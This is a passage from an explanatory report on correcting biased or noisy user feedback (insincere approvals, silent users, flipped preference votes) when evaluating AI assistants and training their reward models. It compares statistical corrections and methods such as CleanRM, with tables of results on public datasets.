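In the earlier example, where α was 1, β was 0.40 and the recorded rate was 76 per cent, the formula recovers the true share:

(0.76 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.60

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this as the classic way to estimate how common something is with an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. They estimate the grader's error rates from a smaller set of answers that people have also graded.

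For user ratings, the equivalent is a random sample of people who first answer the ordinary prompt and later give a careful opinion in private. The share of privately dissatisfied people who had approved is an estimate of β. A formula from Lee and colleagues gives the precision of the corrected figure. If α is known to be 1 and β is estimated from 100 dissatisfied people, the standard error is about 4 points with 1,000 ordinary ratings. A million ordinary ratings would only reduce it to 3.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from β. The company should therefore spend its money on additional private answers.

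The correction repairs the average but not the individual labels, since it can be used to calculate that about 160 of the 760 approvals were insincere but not which ones. The estimate also becomes unstable when α and β are close. If 60 per cent of satisfied users and 50 per cent of dissatisfied ones approve, an error of one percentage point in the recorded rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate.

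A more serious failure occurs when β depends on the response. Suppose that, in the earlier comparison between version A and the warmer version B, the company measures a β of 0.4 for A and uses it for both:

| | Recorded approval | Corrected with A's β | Corrected with its own β | Truly satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 82% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Version B | 88% | 80% | 60% | 60% |

The shared correction widens B's false lead from 6 points to 10. Using B's own β of 0.7 ranks the versions correctly.

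Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of failure in practice when AI models graded other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one grader's α − β was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. When Fiedler used the grader's error rates on one model's biology answers to correct the results for both, the corrected results ranked the better model as worse, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring α − β separately for each model before using a shared correction. For feedback prompts, that means collecting some private answers about every version of the assistant, especially when a new version has a different tone.

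### Weighting for silence

The correction above assumes that everyone answers. When people can stay silent, a company can weight each answer by one divided by the chance of receiving it. In the earlier example of a voluntary button, the chances were 2 per cent for satisfied users and 4 per cent for dissatisfied ones. Each of the 12 approvals counts for 50 users and each of the 16 disapprovals for 25, so the totals become 600 and 400. Approval rises from 43 per cent to the correct 60 per cent.

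The company doesn't know those chances. It can measure how often daily users or phone users respond and weight by that. But if dissatisfied daily users respond twice as often as satisfied ones, the bias remains within the group, as it did in the surveys about volunteering. A random sample that also reaches users who don't usually respond would help measure the difference.

Wang and colleagues tried to estimate both satisfaction and the chance of a reaction from behaviour such as copying. They assume that a reaction occurs only if the user is satisfied and also inclined to react. If y is the estimated chance that a response satisfies the user and t the chance that the user is inclined to react, then:

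P(satisfied | no reaction) = y × (1 − t)/(1 − y × t)

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a user is satisfied with a response, and only satisfied users give positive feedback. If 90 per cent of satisfied users would give it, as might be the case when the feedback is copying text they wanted to copy, silence lowers the chance of satisfaction to 13 per cent. If only 2 per cent would, the chance stays at about 60 per cent, so silence provides almost no information. Meta ignored this difference when it labelled every message without a heart as 0.

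The team tested the method on three public datasets of rated AI responses, hiding most of the ratings to imitate users who don't react. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the original ratings and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating.

| Treatment of silence | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as dissatisfaction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
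| The same, with ordinary weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Estimated as above | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Ordinary weighting helped little, and on HelpSteer it made the predictions worse. It adjusted for how likely users were to react but still treated silent users as dissatisfied.

The gains are large, but the researchers simulated who reacted. In real data, the reactions to a response only reveal y × t. A response that a tenth of users copy may be a good answer that few people need to copy, or a poor one that satisfied users nearly always copy. The method relies on assumptions about how people behave to separate y from t, and its proof of accuracy holds only if the estimates are right. The method also doesn't account for accidental or polite reactions.

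### Training on labels that may be wrong

A company can also use the error rates in training. In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues correct each label's effect on the reward model. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.4, an approval keeps its normal weight, while a disapproval counts as 1.67 disapprovals and subtracts 0.67 of an approval. For the 1,000 users in the earlier example, the 760 approvals and 240 disapprovals then have the same total effect as 600 sincere approvals and 400 sincere disapprovals.

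The error rates α and β may vary between responses, so CleanRM estimates both for each response. It uses a small set of clean labels (5 per cent of the training data in the experiments) and searches for error rates that make the corrected noisy labels agree with clean labels on similar responses.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to comparisons, without a clean set. The method estimates the chance that each vote is the wrong way round. It ignores a vote when that chance is one half, and when the chance is higher, it can learn from the opposite of the recorded vote.

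Both teams compared their method with no correction and with a single error rate for all the data:

| Test | No correction | One error rate | Varying error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanRM on HelpSteer, R² | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| CleanRM on UltraFeedback, R² | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| CleanRM on PKU-SafeRLHF, R² | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Xu and colleagues on UltraFeedback, 40% of votes reversed, accuracy | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

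In the last row, the correction with a single error rate did worse than guessing, which would score 50 per cent. CleanRM's single-rate version also assumed that false approvals and false disapprovals were equally common, which may explain part of its disadvantage. The better reward models also produced better assistants. When Pan and colleagues used reward models to train a small model to avoid harmful answers, it scored 0.67 on one safety test without correction and 0.79 with CleanRM.

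Both teams added the errors to the data themselves. Xu and colleagues made the errors depend on features such as the length of the answers, then let their method use length to find them, which made the test favourable to it. Their method also assumes that a vote for either answer in a pair is equally likely to be reversed. Social pressure to favour the warmer answer would reverse only votes against it, so the method isn't designed for this kind of bias. CleanRM estimates false approvals and false disapprovals separately, so it can represent this bias, but only in ratings of single responses. It also needs sincere labels for enough warm and blunt answers to learn the difference.

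Another approach is to leave out suspicious labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, train on a chosen share of the data and drop the labels that fit worst with those on similar responses. They also ran an existing tool on public datasets to find likely errors, and it flagged from 1 per cent of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF to 48 per cent in SHP. It flagged 39 per cent in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, though many of these labels may reflect honest differences of opinion.

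Dropping unusual labels could make pressure more harmful. In the example above, 88 per cent of users approve of the warm version B. The disapprovals are all sincere, but because they are in the minority, a filter that removes unusual labels would probably drop them and keep the polite approvals, which make up 28 per cent of ratings.

Stricter filters also lose good labels. Kongsilp's program for classifying users' reactions misclassified far fewer polite failures once it required a clear verdict, but the share of plain acceptances it counted as approval fell from 70 to 59 per cent.

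### What each kind of feedback is good for

No correction suits every kind of feedback, because the errors differ in direction and in whether they depend on the response. A company may also use a signal for one purpose but not another, as Meta did when it used predicted thumbs to rank candidate responses but not in reinforcement learning.

In the table below, monitoring means tracking satisfaction or finding faults. A dagger marks entries based on direct evidence from people's feedback on AI. The others are inferred from surveys, marketplaces and universities, or from the calculations above.

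| Feedback | Likely direction of error | More credible answer | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two answers | None on average if people guess; otherwise towards length, confidence or warmth | A strong preference† | Training, with less weight on weak preferences |
| Rating behind a gate | Towards an even split if people press at random; towards approval if disapproving is harder | Disapproval, if it is the harder answer | Neither, unless the company has measured the errors |
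| Rating requested by the assistant | Towards approval | Disapproval | Neither, unless the company has measured the errors for each version |
| Voluntary thumbs | Either way, depending on who responds; predicted thumbs favour long answers and farewells† | Thumbs-down with a reason | Monitoring, mainly to find faults; risky as a direct reward in training† |
| Written correction | Towards criticism, since satisfied users write less† | A specific complaint† | Monitoring; training after checks, with mixed results so far† |
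| Rating after the outcome is known | Less inflated by false promises†; may miss people who have stopped responding | Either, if the user can see the outcome | Monitoring; promising for training, but tested only with simulated raters |
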